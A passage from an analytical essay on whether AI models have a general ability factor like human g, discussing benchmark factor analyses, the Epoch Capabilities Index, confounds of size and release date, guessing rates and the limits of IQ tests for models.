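One explanation for the slow crossing is that language models make up for modest learning ability with enormous knowledge. They have read far more than any person could, including many worked solutions, which lets them compete with people who learn much faster, but more knowledge raises their performance only gradually. Another explanation is that models learn largely by imitating human text. The internet has plenty of writing by ordinary people but few examples of brilliant thinking, so progress might slow once models can imitate an average person.

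In 2019, Barnett distinguished learning ability from competence. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, easily beats a casual player, but he has practised for several hours a day since he was five. AlphaGo reached the top of the human range in competence when it matched the Go champion Lee Sedol, but it needed a hundred million games, 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 Lee had played. Barnett argued that people learn at similar speeds, and that most of the wide range in human performance comes from practice and from what he called broken parts, such as a tendency to lose concentration.

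If he is right, the decades AI spent crossing the human range in chess mostly reflect differences in people's training, and their ability to learn may be nearly equal. He proposed checking whether people with the same background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly the same rate. School results can't answer this, because correlations between test scores don't show how much children's learning speeds differ.

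Nobody has fully explained why AI needs so much more data than people do. Gwern finds none of the proposed explanations satisfactory in *llm catapult*. One is that researchers have had little reason to make game-playing programs use less data, because a program can so easily play against itself. Another is that most networks are still smaller than a human brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data. If so, slow learning may be temporary.

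The ARC-AGI-3 test addresses the question more directly by putting a person or model into unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This is good evidence against the idea that the best models rely only on stored solutions. But Astra used special software that preserved its reasoning between steps. With the test's standard software, the best score was 62.7 percent. The puzzles are also simple closed worlds, and a model that has read about thousands of games has a head start in guessing the rules of a new one.

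### Where AI stood in late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of AI crossing the human range quickly. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31 percent by solving 15 of 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that it had solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved.

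These 14 months support the claim about speed, but only for the top of the range, because most people couldn't solve any of the problems. AI took a little over two years to reach the level of research mathematicians if it reached the bottom of the human range in 2024, as Yudkowsky suggests, or almost four years if we count from the first widely used chatbots in late 2022.

Astra has also gone beyond what mathematicians had done. In August 2026 OpenAI published its solutions to ten open problems, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central question in the theory of symmetry. The computing for all ten solutions cost about $2,000. Epoch AI now also tests models on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026, as Burnham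 describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Astra's results support the claim that intelligence can exceed the human range, but they don't show by how much, because mathematicians might have solved the same problems with more time.

Tests of whether AI can do AI research mostly use narrow tasks with easily verified results, and agents now make progress on these, according to Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Much of AI research is more open-ended, and there is little evidence on how well agents do this kind of work.

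To test this, researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They then asked the papers' authors to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

These failures are evidence against AI crossing the human range quickly in open-ended research, though two papers are a small sample and the comparison is with skilled researchers. They don't show that intelligence can go only a little beyond the human level. None of the AI results is evidence about whether human brains are alike in design, which only the study of brains and genes can settle.

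## Do AI models have a general factor of their own?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so researchers who analyse their scores find a general factor. It accounts for 50 to 90 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent for human g. Much of the factor reflects how large the models are and when they came out, so the higher percentage doesn't show that models have a more unified intelligence than people. But the factor helps predict how well a model will do on a test it hasn't taken, at least if the test resembles earlier ones.

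### Models in place of people

Researchers apply Spearman's method to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method.

The first large studies were *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models.

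| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for one factor |

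Burnell and colleagues concluded that models have three abilities, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). But they rotated the factors, which can hide a general factor, as it may have in chimpanzees. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula used earlier for animals, an unrotated first component would account for at least 58 percent of the variance.

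In Ilić and Gignac's data, all 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. For people the average is usually 0.45 to 0.50. Part of the difference is precision, since a model can answer 10,000 questions, and longer tests measure ability more precisely than the shorter ones people can manage. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a full IQ battery, and none measured spatial ability.

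### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a regularly updated measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken most of them, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. The method, introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

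expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should then score 50 percent, a model at 130 about 12 percent, and a model at 160 about 73 percent. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models took both of their benchmarks.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since these two models don't change, the average model's score can rise from year to year, whereas the average IQ is always 100.

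Epoch AI says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the steps depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. Epoch's formula supports this objection. If Epoch squared every capability and difficulty and changed the curve to match, all the expected scores would stay the same, but equal steps would become unequal.

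### How much of the factor is size and date?

Newer models are usually better at everything, and this alone makes scores on different benchmarks correlate. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 percent of the variance on a benchmark of school mathematics and 72 percent on one of graduate-level science. Taking square roots, the scores correlate with date at 0.69 and 0.85. Date alone would therefore make the two benchmarks correlate at 0.58 (0.69 × 0.85), even if they had nothing else in common.

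Krakauer removed this trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The first component's share of the variance then fell from 90 percent to 77 percent, so release date explains only part of the factor. Krakauer also reports a share of 64 percent among the newest models, but that figure is based on only four models.

Models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size, which researchers usually measure by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size accounts for about 47 percent of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor and 29 percent in Ilić and Gignac's, so Kearns's claim that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size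 may be too strong.

However, the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because a developer can also train a small model on more text. Training compute, the total amount of computation used to train a model, reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Ruan and colleagues examined families of models, each built by one developer in the same way at different sizes. Within each family, the logarithm of training compute accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance in the first component. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute, so capability also depends on the developer's methods.

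The range of models also affects the result. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. If we selected models whose scores on one benchmark had only a quarter of the full sample's standard deviation, a correlation of 0.73 with another benchmark would fall to about 0.26 under the range-restriction formula. A factor that easily separates old models from new ones may therefore be much less useful for choosing between this year's best models.

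### Neither one species nor many

Developers design the variation among models. They choose each model's size and training data, often to improve its scores on the same benchmarks that researchers later analyse. Children, by contrast, get a random mixture of their parents' genes, and nobody designs them to do well on IQ tests. Models also vary in size far more than human brains do. The largest model in Burnell and colleagues' sample has about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest.

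Models also differ from separate species. Species adapted to different ways of life over millions of years, while most language models share a basic design, are trained on much of the same text and are built for similar customers. All copies of a model are also identical, whereas a species' average summarises many different individuals.

Developers can also merge two models or release a slightly altered copy of one. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing those that were too similar. Their results hardly changed when they kept more of the similar models, so near-duplicates didn't create the factor. But many of the 591 still share an origin, so the sample contains fewer than 591 independent cases.

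Selective breeding is a closer comparison. Suppose breeders selected maize for oil, protein and yield at the same time, and all three rose over the generations. Someone who compared plants from different generations would find a general factor of maize quality. That factor would reflect the breeders' aims, even if the three traits had no genes in common.

### What the factor leaves out

According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. These benchmarks range from science questions to operating a computer, which may be why the share is lower than in most other studies. A second component is hard to distinguish from chance. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks with software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models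 were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on programming and similar work.

Krakauer removed the general factor from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation, but with five benchmarks, arithmetic alone makes the average about −1/4. The benchmarks have almost equal weights in the factor, so subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. A model that scores above expectation on one benchmark must therefore score below it on others. The two strong positive correlations, one between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and the other between school mathematics and programming, are better evidence of specialisation.

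Two models can also have similar general scores but behave very differently when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and allows a model to decline. The firm also reports how often each model guesses on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In October and November 2026 it published these rates:

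| Model | Guesses when it can't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the firm's general index in October and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November, so the gap between them doesn't reflect a large difference in overall strength. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses on 59 percent of the other 40 questions while the other guesses on only 4 percent. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about two. A doctor or lawyer relying on the first would get wrong answers far more often, even though the two models are equally accurate.

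A low rate of guessing doesn't show that a model is highly capable. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1 percent.

### What does an IQ test show about a model?

*IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) describes a steep rise in models' scores on IQ-style tests. The data include a public Mensa test, whose questions may have been in the models' training data, and tests kept offline.

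If a woman scores 130 on an IQ test, a psychologist can infer that she can follow the plot of a film, as nearly all adults can, and that she probably has a larger vocabulary than average. Neither inference works for an AI model with the same score, because the model may lack abilities that humans share, and we can't infer from correlations among people which of its abilities go together.

The technical problem is a lack of measurement invariance, which also makes it hard to compare IQ scores across generations. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that researchers can't interpret a model's score as they would a person's without first testing for invariance between people and models.

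The clearest failures come from personality tests. These often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and someone who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on the opposite sets of statements had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 among people but 0.61 to 0.81 among models, so models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other too. Such answering habits accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in models' responses, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

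Agreeing with everything doesn't help on an IQ test, because the questions have correct answers. But a model may find those answers by a method that fails when the question changes slightly. Kearns cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, greatly altered models' scores. A person who can solve an arithmetic problem can still solve it when the names change.

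People and models may also find different things difficult. Most people do well on simple visual puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Epoch's formula can't fit both patterns on one scale, because it gives the person or model with the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark.

### Achievement or intelligence?

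*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve new goals. The definition is the same for people and machines, except that people rely on perception and thought and machines on computation. The paper uses the term artificial achievement for a system's good performance that comes from training on similar tasks, or artificial expertise when that performance reaches a high level. For example, a student who solves a number series shows intelligence if she has never seen one before, but achievement if she has practised hundreds.

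They concluded in 2024 that the evidence pointed more to achievement than to intelligence. The evidence has since changed. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that had been open for years, so it couldn't have memorised the solutions. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience at a complex board game. Novelty is also a matter of degree, since a new theorem may depend on familiar methods.

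Gignac and Szodorai also propose defining artificial general intelligence as the variance that different systems' scores have in common. This shared variance isn't a level of ability, so a group of weak models could have it. A single superintelligence couldn't if there were no other systems to compare it with, just as a population of identical people would have no g. The definition describes how systems differ, so it can't replace the usual meaning of the term, which concerns what one system can do.

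### Is there a single scale at all?

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* distinguishes "familiar intelligence", which has humanlike strengths and weaknesses, from "strange intelligence", which may be far better than humans at one task and far worse at another. Even within one subject, a strange intelligence may combine brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make.

The paper argues that any single scale would be arbitrary, because another reasonable choice of tasks and weights could give a very different ranking. Human abilities would also look uneven by other standards, since people can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

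The weight given to each ability matters less when abilities correlate strongly. Suppose we divide 12 benchmarks into two sets of six and add up each model's scores on each set. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's data, the two totals will correlate at 0.94. If the correlations are only 0.26, as they might be among models of similar strength, the totals will correlate at 0.68. A single scale is therefore a good guide to large differences between models but a poor guide to small ones. It also covers only the kinds of task that have benchmarks, and it may not work for comparing models with people.

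### Does the factor predict new tasks?

The best argument for a general factor in AI models is that it helps with prediction. Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The predictions were accurate, but they relied heavily on programming ability, not just on the general factor.

Kearns left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and tested how well models' scores on it could be predicted. One method summarised each model's scores on the other 18 tasks with five components, of which the first was by far the largest. It then used the weaker 80 percent of scores on the omitted task to predict the strongest 20 percent. On all 19 tasks, this method was more accurate than a prediction from model size alone. Its average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for size. One unusually hard task inflated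 both figures, which would be 0.99 and 2.35 without it.

This is good evidence that scores on other tests carry information beyond a model's size. But all 19 tasks come from the same collection, so the result doesn't show that the factor would predict success at something very different, such as running a business.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on every kind of task, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them. The question resembles the dispute over whether g has a single cause. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

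Both worlds produce the same correlations, but they differ in how a model should do on tasks that no developer has worked on. Epoch suggests giving models an unusual benchmark and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual, though, because they don't know what the models trained on. Developers could test this more directly by training two copies of a model, giving only one extra practice in chemistry, and testing both on law. If the practice also improved legal reasoning, that would be evidence for a deeper general ability. If it improved only chemistry, each new skill would need its own training.
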